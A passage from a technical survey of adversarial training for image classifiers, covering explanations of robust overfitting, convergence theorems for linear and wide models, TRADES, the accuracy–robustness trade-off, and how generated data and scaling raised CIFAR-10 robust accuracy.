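The bound gives a reason to stop adversarial training early, but it only partly fits the experiments. It grows in proportion to the learning rate, so a tenfold cut should slow the overfitting, yet on CIFAR-10 the overfitting begins just after such a cut. The term with ε does not shrink as n grows, so the bound does not explain the finding that more data helps, though it does not contradict it, since it is only an upper limit.

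The evidence on ε is mixed too. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, with a fixed learning rate and ε between 2/255 and 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The drop in robust test accuracy from the best epoch to the last shrank as ε grew, from 5.3 points to 4.6 and then 3.2. But it stayed between 10% and 12% of the best accuracy, so the drop in points may have shrunk mainly because the best accuracy was lower at larger ε.

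### Sharp minima and low-loss examples

Another explanation is that training ends at a sharp minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. The loss on new images has its minimum at slightly different weights, so the weights at a sharp training minimum may give a high loss on new images.

In 2020, Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial weight perturbation, which trains for flatter minima. The method attacks the images as usual, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked images. SGD minimises the loss at these altered weights, so a solution that works only at one precise setting of the weights gets a high training loss.

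Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, traced robust overfitting to attacked training images with a low loss. It still occurred when they removed high-loss attacked images from epoch 100 onwards, but disappeared when they removed low-loss ones from the start of training. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became low only after the learning rate was cut. Yu and colleagues note that Dong and colleagues (2022) had instead blamed high-loss images.

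The result of the removal experiment is consistent with more than one cause of robust overfitting. Ignoring an image once its loss is low stops the network from fitting it further, much as early stopping does for the whole training set, so we would expect the same result if excessive fitting were the cause.

Yu and colleagues then tried two ways to keep low-loss images in training without letting the network fit them too closely. On CIFAR-10, they counted a loss below 1.5 as low. At a loss of 1.5, the correct label has a probability of about 22%, so this group includes every image that the network classifies correctly with confidence. The first method, loss scaling, multiplies each low loss by the factor that raises it to 1.5, which enlarges the image's gradient and makes SGD take a larger step on it. The second perturbs the weights, but chooses the perturbation using only the low-loss images.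 The table gives both methods' accuracies for an 18-layer network at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Loss scaling almost eliminated the decline under PGD and appeared to improve robustness, but its best accuracy under AutoAttack was 28%, well below that of plain PGD training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the network's sensitivity to attacks that rescale its scores.

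Weight perturbation also remained effective under AutoAttack. Its success is consistent with both explanations, since it favours flatter minima and makes low-loss images harder to fit.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues suggest that a network that keeps fitting images it already classifies well comes to rely less on features shared between classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In a picture of a car, a wheel raises the scores for both "car" and "truck". Early in training, relying on wheels lowers the loss because it helps to rule out the other eight classes. Later, the network has mostly ruled those out, and the remaining probability of "truck" keeps the loss above zero. The network can then lower its training loss by relying on features found only in cars, or by memorising the images. Those features may not be enough to classify a new image that an attacker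 has altered, where the wheel would have helped.

To measure this, they broke the score for each class into contributions from the features in the network's last layer. They averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities measures how much the network relies on shared features. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, this sum rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust epoch, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Robust accuracy at these points was 36.9%, 47.8% and 42.5%.

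They also analysed a three-class linear classifier. Above a certain ε, adversarial training gives shared features a weight of zero, although a positive weight would make the classifier more robust. The model is very simple, but it shows that minimising the adversarial loss can remove useful features even when the attack is exact.

This explanation fits the success of soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes. In knowledge distillation, for example, a network learns partly from the output probabilities of another network, the teacher. If the teacher gives "truck" a small probability on a picture of a car, relying on the wheel adds less to the loss. In Wei and colleagues' distillation experiment, the network's use of shared features hardly changed between the best epoch and the last.

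The evidence that losing shared features causes the decline in robustness is still indirect, and the two may only occur together. At the end of training, the network relied on shared features about half as much as at epoch 10, yet it was more robust. Wei and colleagues also measured a fall in the use of shared features to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, but the loss of local linearity is a better-supported cause of the lost robustness in that case.

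### Weight averaging and data augmentation

Weight averaging does not change the training updates, but it tests the network with the average of its weights from many steps. Weight changes that point in different directions at different steps partly cancel in the average. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, averaging over the whole run halves their upper bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new data, though not necessarily the gap itself. Averaging also does not worsen their bound on the training loss in this setting.

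Many researchers use a moving average of the weights like Pan's. Pan's setting averages over roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch. If the weights get steadily worse for a hundred epochs, the average will too, with a delay of a few epochs, so a long run may still need early stopping.

Recent results support weight averaging. In the benchmark that Pan reported in 2026, weight averaging raised the accuracy of PGD-trained models under AutoAttack by about three to six points, depending on the dataset. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the improvement came from preventing robust overfitting.

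Data augmentation makes training images harder to memorise. Cutout blanks out a random square in each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Rice and colleagues tested both methods and stronger weight penalties on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. The table gives the robust test error for the best setting of each method.

| Remedy | Lowest error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
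| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Cutout and mixup limited the late rise in robust test error to between two and three percentage points. But even the best epochs of these runs were hardly better than early stopping alone, and stronger settings kept the network from learning well. Only additional images clearly improved on early stopping, with a lowest error of 40.2%. These results cover the augmentation techniques of 2020, and Wei and colleagues list newer forms among the remedies that researchers have since proposed.

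### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very little data, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang showed this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) for attacks that remove information about the class, such as covering part of an object.

They proved it for a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions. The first entry of each input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all remaining entries are noise. The attacker may change only the first entry, by less than r/2, so its sign still identifies the class after any attack. The ideal classifier would use only the first entry.

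With so few examples, the noise entries also separate the training set by chance. SGD on the logistic loss tends towards the classifier with the widest margin, which uses both the signal and the noise. A training attack of size ε shrinks the apparent distance between the classes in the first entry from r to r − 2ε, which makes that entry less useful than the noise. With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the distance falls from 12 to 3, and the weight on the signal relative to the noise falls to a quarter. The classifier becomes less sensitive to the attack but makes so many more mistakes on unaltered inputs that its robust error also rises.

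Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of water birds and land birds, using a network already trained on ImageNet. When the attacker could darken or brighten the bird, adversarial training raised robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. With motion blur, adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. It also hurt on small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the attacker could black out a two-by-two-pixel square. Searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training made the result worse. In the bird experiments, early stopping did not prevent the harm.

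They do not claim that this happens with small ℓ∞ changes, which usually leave the object fully recognisable. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel, and may put very little of the total change into the features that identify the class.

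## What is proved about convergence (2018 to 2026)

In both catastrophic and robust overfitting, SGD keeps lowering its training loss while the network becomes less robust. A convergence theorem states what a training run must eventually reach. For adversarial training, such a theorem has to deal with an attack that changes after every update and usually stops short of the true maximum. It also has to choose a target, and published theorems aim at three different ones:

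- A stationary point is a set of parameters at which the gradient of the adversarial loss is zero. This is a weak target, since a network with all its weights at zero, which ignores its input, can meet it.
- A low adversarial loss is what robustness requires, since a maximum below log 2 rules out an adversarial example.
- An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a saddle point in the strict sense, where neither the model nor the attacker gains by changing its own choice alone. Training can succeed without one, as the earlier example g(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)² shows.

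### A penalty in place of a limit

The inner maximisation is hard because the loss can have many peaks inside the ball. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, removed the limit on the change and made the attacker pay for distance instead. With half the squared Euclidean length as the cost and γ as its price, the loss on one example becomes

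$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta}\Big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big]$$

Suppose the loss is smooth in the input, so that its slope changes by at most L_xx per unit of distance. The penalty adds downward curvature γ in every direction. If γ is larger than L_xx, the expression in brackets is strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent approaches quickly from any starting point. Because the maximiser is unique, ties cannot occur, and the gradient at the attacked input is the true gradient of φ.

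Let F be the average of φ over the data. For a loss that need not be convex in θ, Sinha and colleagues prove that T steps of SGD with a suitable constant step size satisfy

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\varphi\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{\gamma - L_{xx}}\,\nu$$

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient from one example, Δ is how far F starts above its lowest value, and L_φ bounds how fast the gradient of F changes with θ. L_θx bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. The attack may miss the inner maximum by up to ν. The first term halves when T grows fourfold. The second does not shrink with T, so a fixed attack error leaves a fixed uncertainty about how close training gets to a stationary point, and this uncertainty grows as γ approaches L_xx.

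The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, but the penalty also gives a way to check the final model. By the definition of φ, no change of Euclidean length r can raise the loss above φ + γr²/2. For example, the logistic classifier with w = (2, −1) has L_xx = 1.25. With γ = 2 and the input (1, 0.5), the attacker moves the input by 0.388, which raises the loss to 0.426 and incurs a penalty of 0.150, so φ is 0.276. The bound stays below 0.693, the loss at the decision boundary, for every r up to 0.646, so no change of that length can fool the classifier. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.671.

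This check is possible because the attack finds the real maximum. Deep networks meet the conditions only if their activations are smooth and the attacker is fairly weak. At the maximum, the length of the change equals the length of the input gradient divided by the penalty γ, so a large γ keeps the attacker close to the original image. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst input is NP-hard for ReLU networks, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, so they used exponential linear units, a smooth alternative. On MNIST, with the γ they chose, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

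The paper describes the method as a heuristic for stronger attackers, and in tests against them it did worse than other adversarial training. The 2017 networks had ReLU units and faced ℓ∞ changes as large as 0.3, so the theorem does not cover them.

### Inexact attacks and very wide networks

*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, which Wang and colleagues first presented in 2019, keeps the ℓ∞ ball and asks how much an unfinished attack matters. They score an attacked input x′ by how much further the loss could rise within the ball if it were linear at x′:

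$$c(x') = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)$$

A score of zero means x′ is a stationary point of the inner problem. In the example with w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.25, the score is 0.137 at the original input and zero at the worst corner, (0.75, 0.75).

Their theorem has the same form as the bound above. SGD approaches a stationary point of the adversarial loss, up to an error proportional to the largest score remaining after the attack. But the theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout each ball. Real networks violate this assumption, since the 2017 restarts ended at many separate maxima and a strongly concave function has only one. Logistic regression violates it too, even though its inner problem has an exact solution, because its loss is convex in the input. A zero score is also weak evidence of a strong attack when the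 loss has several peaks, because the score is zero even at a poor local maximum.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treated networks so wide that training barely moves any weight. Such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters, so the loss on a fixed input is nearly convex in θ. Each attacked batch can then count as one round of an online learning problem, in which the learner's average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best fixed choice. For one image, with δₜ the change found at step t and θ* any fixed parameters near the starting point,

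$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta_t, x+\delta_t, y) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\theta^*, x+\delta_t, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)$$

The first step leaves out an error that shrinks with more training and greater width. The second step holds for any attack because no attack can produce a loss above the maximum. Therefore, if some nearby parameters are robust, the loss on the left must become low.

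However, the left side is the measured adversarial loss, so the guarantee covers only the attack used in training. It would hold even for an attack that never changed the image, but would then show only that ordinary training works. This kind of theorem is therefore compatible with the failure of FGSM training in 2017. The near-linear regime is also far from ordinary practice, where networks are much narrower and their weights move far from their initial values.

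### Gradient steps and full fits on linear classifiers

Stronger guarantees exist for linear classifiers, where the worst-case attack can be computed exactly. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) studies Euclidean attacks of length ε on training data that a linear classifier can separate. The margin is the distance y(w·x)/‖w‖ from the boundary to the nearest training point, and m* is the largest margin any linear classifier achieves. The paper assumes that ε is smaller than m*, so a robust classifier exists, and that no input is longer than 1.

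The perceptron, a classic learning rule, shows most simply why gradient steps work. At each step the rule draws an example, attacks it and updates w only if the attack succeeds, by adding yx − εw/‖w‖. Every update moves w by at least m* − ε in the direction of the best classifier. After T updates, though, the length of w is at most (1 + ε)√T. Progress in one direction cannot exceed the total length, so

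$$T(m^* - \varepsilon) \le (1+\varepsilon)\sqrt{T}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad T \le \Big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{m^*-\varepsilon}\Big)^2$$

With m* = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the rule makes at most 25 updates, after which every training example has a margin of at least 0.25.

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues prove that gradient descent on attacked inputs lowers the adversarial training loss roughly as (ln t)²/t, where t is the number of steps. They prove a similar result, with high probability, for the averaged weights of SGD. Once the average loss over n examples falls below (log 2)/n, every training example is safe from the attack. With the same m* and ε, 100 examples and the largest step size the theorem allows, their bound guarantees this after about 1.7 million steps. This is a worst-case figure, and the margin reached ε quickly in their experiments on small datasets.

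Ordinary gradient descent also tends towards the largest margin on separable data, but it can be very slow. Take a single example x = (1, 0) with label +1, and start from the bad weights (0, 10) with a step size of 1. Ordinary training increases the first weight only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps and never changes the second, so it needs more than 300 steps to reach a margin of 0.5. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 also shrinks the second weight and gets there in six. From (0, 20), ordinary training needs about 100,000 steps. (Charles and colleagues print a lower limit for this example that is too high, but their claim that the number grows exponentially is right.)

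An alternative to taking gradient steps is to keep every attacked example and, in each round, return some classifier that separates all of them. This learner may need a number of rounds exponential in the dimension d to achieve a given margin. Each new attack rules out only classifiers that point in similar directions, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart, so in the worst case the learner returns classifiers in these directions one by one.

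The result shows that fitting all past adversarial examples perfectly does not guarantee robustness. It doesn't show that fully solving the outer problem is always harmful, because the exponential number depends on the learner choosing bad separators. A learner that returned the largest-margin separator would not have this problem.

These results do not carry over directly to deep networks because they are about linear classifiers, for which the adversarial loss is convex in the weights and the attack always finds the worst input. The margin guarantee also covers only training examples, and the 2017 networks already resisted PGD on those.

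### Alternating best responses in a linear game

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies training in which both players optimise fully in each round. The attacker finds the worst change to the data for the current classifier, then the learner fits the best linear classifier to the attacked data, without keeping earlier attacks. The learner minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Each feature has mean +μ for one label and −μ for the other, and the features are independent given the label. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μ| is at most ε, because an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each feature by up to ε, can then move its mean to zero or beyond.

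An example with one feature shows the problem. Let x = 0.1y, ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.2. If the weight w is positive, the attacker shifts the data to −0.2y, so the feature predicts the opposite label and the best fit is w = −1. The attacker responds by shifting the original data the other way, to 0.4y, and the best fit becomes w = 2. The learner and attacker repeat these moves forever. The table gives the learner's objective, including the penalty, before and after the attacker responds.

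| Classifier | On the data it was fitted to | After a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| w = −1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| w = 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| w = 0, the robust solution | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After every fit, the training objective is lower than the robust solution's value of 1.0, while the true worst-case value is much higher. (For w = 0, the fitting data are those of the equilibrium attack, which shifts x to zero.)

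Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of any non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign from one round to the next unless it is zero. They also show that the weights never converge if the data have many weak features with means below ε/2 and λ is large enough. In a simulation with about 2,000 such features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time, alternating training ended with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

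The game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium gives the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. At equilibrium, the attacker moves the mean of each non-robust feature exactly to zero, so neither a positive nor a negative weight on it helps the learner. Once the learner gives a feature zero weight, the attacker gains nothing by moving it further. Minimising the adversarial loss directly, with the formula for the worst input substituted into the objective, also gives these features zero weight. In the simulation, this direct method reached about 70% accuracy with or without an attack.

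The 2017 loop takes one gradient step per attack, which avoids most of this problem. In the one-feature example, gradient steps of size 0.1 bring w to within about 0.04 of zero and keep it there. Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart at ε = 64/255. With one gradient step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as minimising the adversarial loss directly. Taking a second step on the same attacked images lowered its robust accuracy by about 10 points, and taking a third lowered it by almost 20 in total.

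For a linear model, the good result with one step follows from the formulas, although the paper calls it surprising. The first gradient at the attacked input equals the gradient of the adversarial loss wherever no weight is zero, so the two methods take the same step. Further steps on old attacks move the method towards the alternating game. The theorem therefore shows a problem with stale attacks more than with standard adversarial training, and these experiments do not extend its account of weights flipping sign to deep networks.

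### Exact dynamics in high dimensions

The results so far bound where training ends or show that it need not converge. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026) instead calculates the whole learning curve for a class of simple models. Each model's output depends on the input a only through a single score w·a. The inputs come from two Gaussian classes, every SGD step uses a new example, and the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. The attack can be computed exactly because it affects the output only through the score.

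In high dimensions, the randomness in SGD largely averages out. Sabelli proves that the adversarial loss and similar quantities stay close to the solution of a system of differential equations, with an error that shrinks as the dimension d grows. The number of steps grows in proportion to d, and the learning rate does not have to shrink beyond the usual scaling by 1/d. The theorem requires the path to stay bounded and away from points where the adversarial loss has no gradient, such as w = 0.

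The formulas are simplest for least squares with one Gaussian class. The attacker adds r‖w‖ to the size of the prediction error, so an error e costs ½(|e| + r‖w‖)². If R is the average loss without an attack, e is Gaussian with standard deviation √(2R), and the average adversarial loss is

$$R + r\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|w\|\sqrt{2R} + \tfrac{r^2}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Let q = ‖w‖/√(2R), the length of the weights relative to the typical error. Differentiating the formula gives

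$$\nabla R_{\text{adv}} = \Big(1 + r\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,q\Big)\big(\nabla R + \lambda_{\text{eff}}\,w\big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{r^2 + r\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1 + r\sqrt{2/\pi}\,q}$$

This is the gradient of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on ‖w‖², except that the learning rate and the penalty both change during training. With r = 0.5 and q = 1, the learning rate is 1.4 times its nominal value and the penalty λ_eff is 0.46. If the typical error falls to a tenth of the weights' length, so that q = 10, the learning rate rises to 5.0 times its nominal value and the penalty falls to 0.06. Adversarial training therefore puts more weight on fitting the data, relative to the penalty, as the fit improves.

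The equivalence is exact for the average direction of the updates. The random part differs slightly, and Sabelli shows that over a fixed training period this makes the two learning curves differ by at most a constant times r². The constant does not grow with the dimension but can depend on the length of training.

Sabelli concludes that no constant learning rate guarantees a steady approach to the minimiser of the adversarial loss. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example has zero loss at the solution, so SGD's random steps shrink to zero there. Any constant learning rate below a fixed threshold then brings SGD steadily closer to the solution. Under attack, even a model that predicts every clean example exactly has an error of r‖w‖, so single examples still move the weights at the minimiser. The largest learning rate that brings SGD closer falls to zero there.

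This doesn't mean that training diverges, because SGD with a constant learning rate can settle at some distance from the minimum. A falling rate can reduce that distance. Sabelli derives an ideal schedule, but it can't be used in practice because it depends on the unknown minimiser. The paper also shows that if q converges, SGD ends at a ridge regression solution in the high-dimensional limit. Sabelli assumes that q converges and supports this only with numerical experiments.

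A model that minimizes the adversarial loss may still be useless. If every input direction has variance 1 and the labels have no noise, then as the learning rate approaches zero, the limit is the true weight vector when r is at most 0.80, half that vector when r is 1, and zero when r is at least 1.25. Against attackers this strong, a model minimizes the adversarial loss by ignoring the input, as the smallest MNIST networks of 2017 did.

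Sabelli's setting leaves out most of what makes deep networks hard to train robustly. The models have no hidden layers, so the attack can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. Each example appears only once, which rules out the repeated fitting that leads to robust overfitting.

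## How objectives, data and scale raised robust accuracy (2019 to 2026)

Progress on deep networks came from experiments rather than convergence theory. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 44% for the 2017 network to almost 74% in 2024. Researchers achieved this by changing the loss, using more training images and making the networks larger. They still trained the networks on adversarial images computed anew at each step.

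### The record on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists published networks with their clean accuracy and their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows the main steps in the record and labels each network with the name of its paper's first author. All are residual networks with widened layers.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
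|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry | 46 million | none | 87.3% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang (TRADES) | 46 million | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon | 36 million | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal | 267 million | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | 267 million | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang | 267 million | generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
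| 2024 | Bartoldson | 366 million | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In April 2026 the 2024 network was still first on RobustBench. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. But when the evaluators approximated the derivative of the new operation, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018, its accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

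### TRADES

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's robust error into clean error and boundary error. The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The two parts add up exactly to the robust error, because an image that is already misclassified needs no attack, and an attacker can fool the classifier on any other image only if the boundary is within ε of that image.

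Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta \in S} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p(x) is the network's list of label probabilities for x, and D measures how far two such lists differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for lists p and q is the sum of p log(p/q) over the labels. Suppose the network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, and an attack changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total is 0.33 with a weight 1/λ of 1 and 1.46 with a weight of 6. The 2017 objective would use only the loss on the attacked picture, which is 0.511.

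The second term doesn't contain the correct label. If the network is confidently wrong about an image and stays wrong in the same way under attack, the term is close to zero, and only the clean loss pushes the network towards the right answer. Unlike the 2017 attack, this one looks for the change that most alters the network's output, regardless of the label. At the original image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and PGD started there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the attack at a tiny random displacement from the image.

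The two-label case shows why the second term controls the boundary error. The classifier gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. If the boundary lies within ε of x, some allowed x′ has a score that is zero or of the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. A loss such as max(0, 1 − a), with a = f(x)f(x′)/λ, is then at least 1. The second term is the average of the largest such loss for each x, so it is at least as high as the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution of data, but the bound may still be loose for photographs.

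The weight 1/λ lets the designer choose between the two errors. The table gives their results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

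It is less clear that the TRADES loss caused record robust accuracy to rise from 44% to 53%. Rice and colleagues matched TRADES using plain PGD training with early stopping. Their best network has 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, though its layers are twice as wide as those of the TRADES network.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. Their example has two labels, y = ±1. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The many other features are each weakly related to the label, with mean ηy and variance 1. The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η.

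With p = 0.95, η = 0.1 and 900 weak features, a classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.87% of the time, because their sum has a mean of 90 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 30. The attacker shifts each feature by 0.2, moving the mean to 90 in the wrong direction and reducing accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.2 cannot turn +1 into −1.

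No classifier can avoid this problem. After the attack, the weak features of a positive example look exactly like those of an ordinary negative one. To resist the attack, a classifier has to predict "positive" when the first feature is +1 and the weak features indicate −1. But unaltered negative examples also look like this when their first feature is wrong, so the classifier gets those wrong. Robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

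Zhang and colleagues give a cruder example. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length ε with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while for a classifier that always gives the same answer, both errors are 50%.

Both examples prove that a conflict can exist, but in both the attacker can make data from one class look largely or entirely like data from the other. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that photographs are mostly not like this at ε = 8/255. The TRADES network of 2019 had a clean accuracy of 84.92%, about ten points below the 94.78% of the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench. By 2024 the gap was about one point, even though robust accuracy had risen by 20 points. Some gap may well remain, since the best ordinary networks are close to 100%.

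For a fixed dataset and architecture, though, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy appears reliably. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats robust training as a constrained problem instead of a weighted sum, with a parameter that sets the balance. Raising this parameter lowered clean accuracy and increased robust accuracy on residual networks of 18 and 50 layers. The conflict that practitioners see therefore depends mostly on how much data and capacity they have.

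### Unlabelled and generated images

Robust learning requires extra examples, but people need not label all of them. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier built from one labelled example can label any number of new ones with few errors, and averaging these newly labelled examples gives a robust classifier. Carmon and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to CIFAR-10 by using an ordinary network to label extra photographs and then adversarially training a second network on them.

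TRADES suits training on unlabelled images because its second term needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines TRADES with unlabelled data. On the unlabelled images, the new network learns to give the same answers as an ordinarily trained teacher network, both before and after an attack. Clean accuracy then suffers less, because the accurate teacher supplies targets for these images as well as the labelled ones.

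RobustBench allows an unusually clean comparison of training data because several groups used the same architecture, a 70-layer network with 267 million parameters.

| Group | Added images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal, 2020 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Rebuffi, 2021 | generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
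| Gowal, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, 2023 | generated, better model | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same paper and are the best-controlled comparison. In that pair, extra photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. Network size mattered less. With the added photographs, Gowal's group raised robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87% by using about seven times as many parameters. An 18-layer network trained with 100 million generated images reached 58.50%, more than the 70-layer network reached without extra data.

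The generated images come from diffusion models, which are neural networks that turn random noise into pictures step by step. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no information about frogs or ships beyond the original 50,000 photographs, but its images still help. It can produce as many different ones as needed, and a network that trains on each only once cannot memorise them. Memorising probably contributes to robust overfitting. Image quality also matters. Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in 2023 and gained 4.6 points over the 2021 result on the same architecture, though their training settings may account for part of that.

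### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more generated data could raise robust accuracy. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They fitted one to 238 training runs, which took over 10²² arithmetic operations in total. The networks had 6 million to 316 million parameters. The generated datasets had 5 million to 100 million images and came from seven generators of different quality. Almost every run used each image only once.

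They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. With N parameters and D training images, their main formula is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{v}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{u}$$

where A, B, E and the exponents are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third does not, so it sets a limit for each generator. At an FID of zero the limit is E, which they estimated at 0.48. A second formula, which also fitted the worst generator, gave 0.52. (This is the TRADES loss on test images, so it mixes clean and robust performance.) The main formula also predicted the losses accurately for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

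According to the formula, with good images the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the images. The record network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, almost a point higher. A longer run produced the 2024 record. It used 500 million generated images, counting repeats, of which 300 million were distinct, and mixed seven generated images with every real one. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Each update, with TRADES and a ten-step attack, took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

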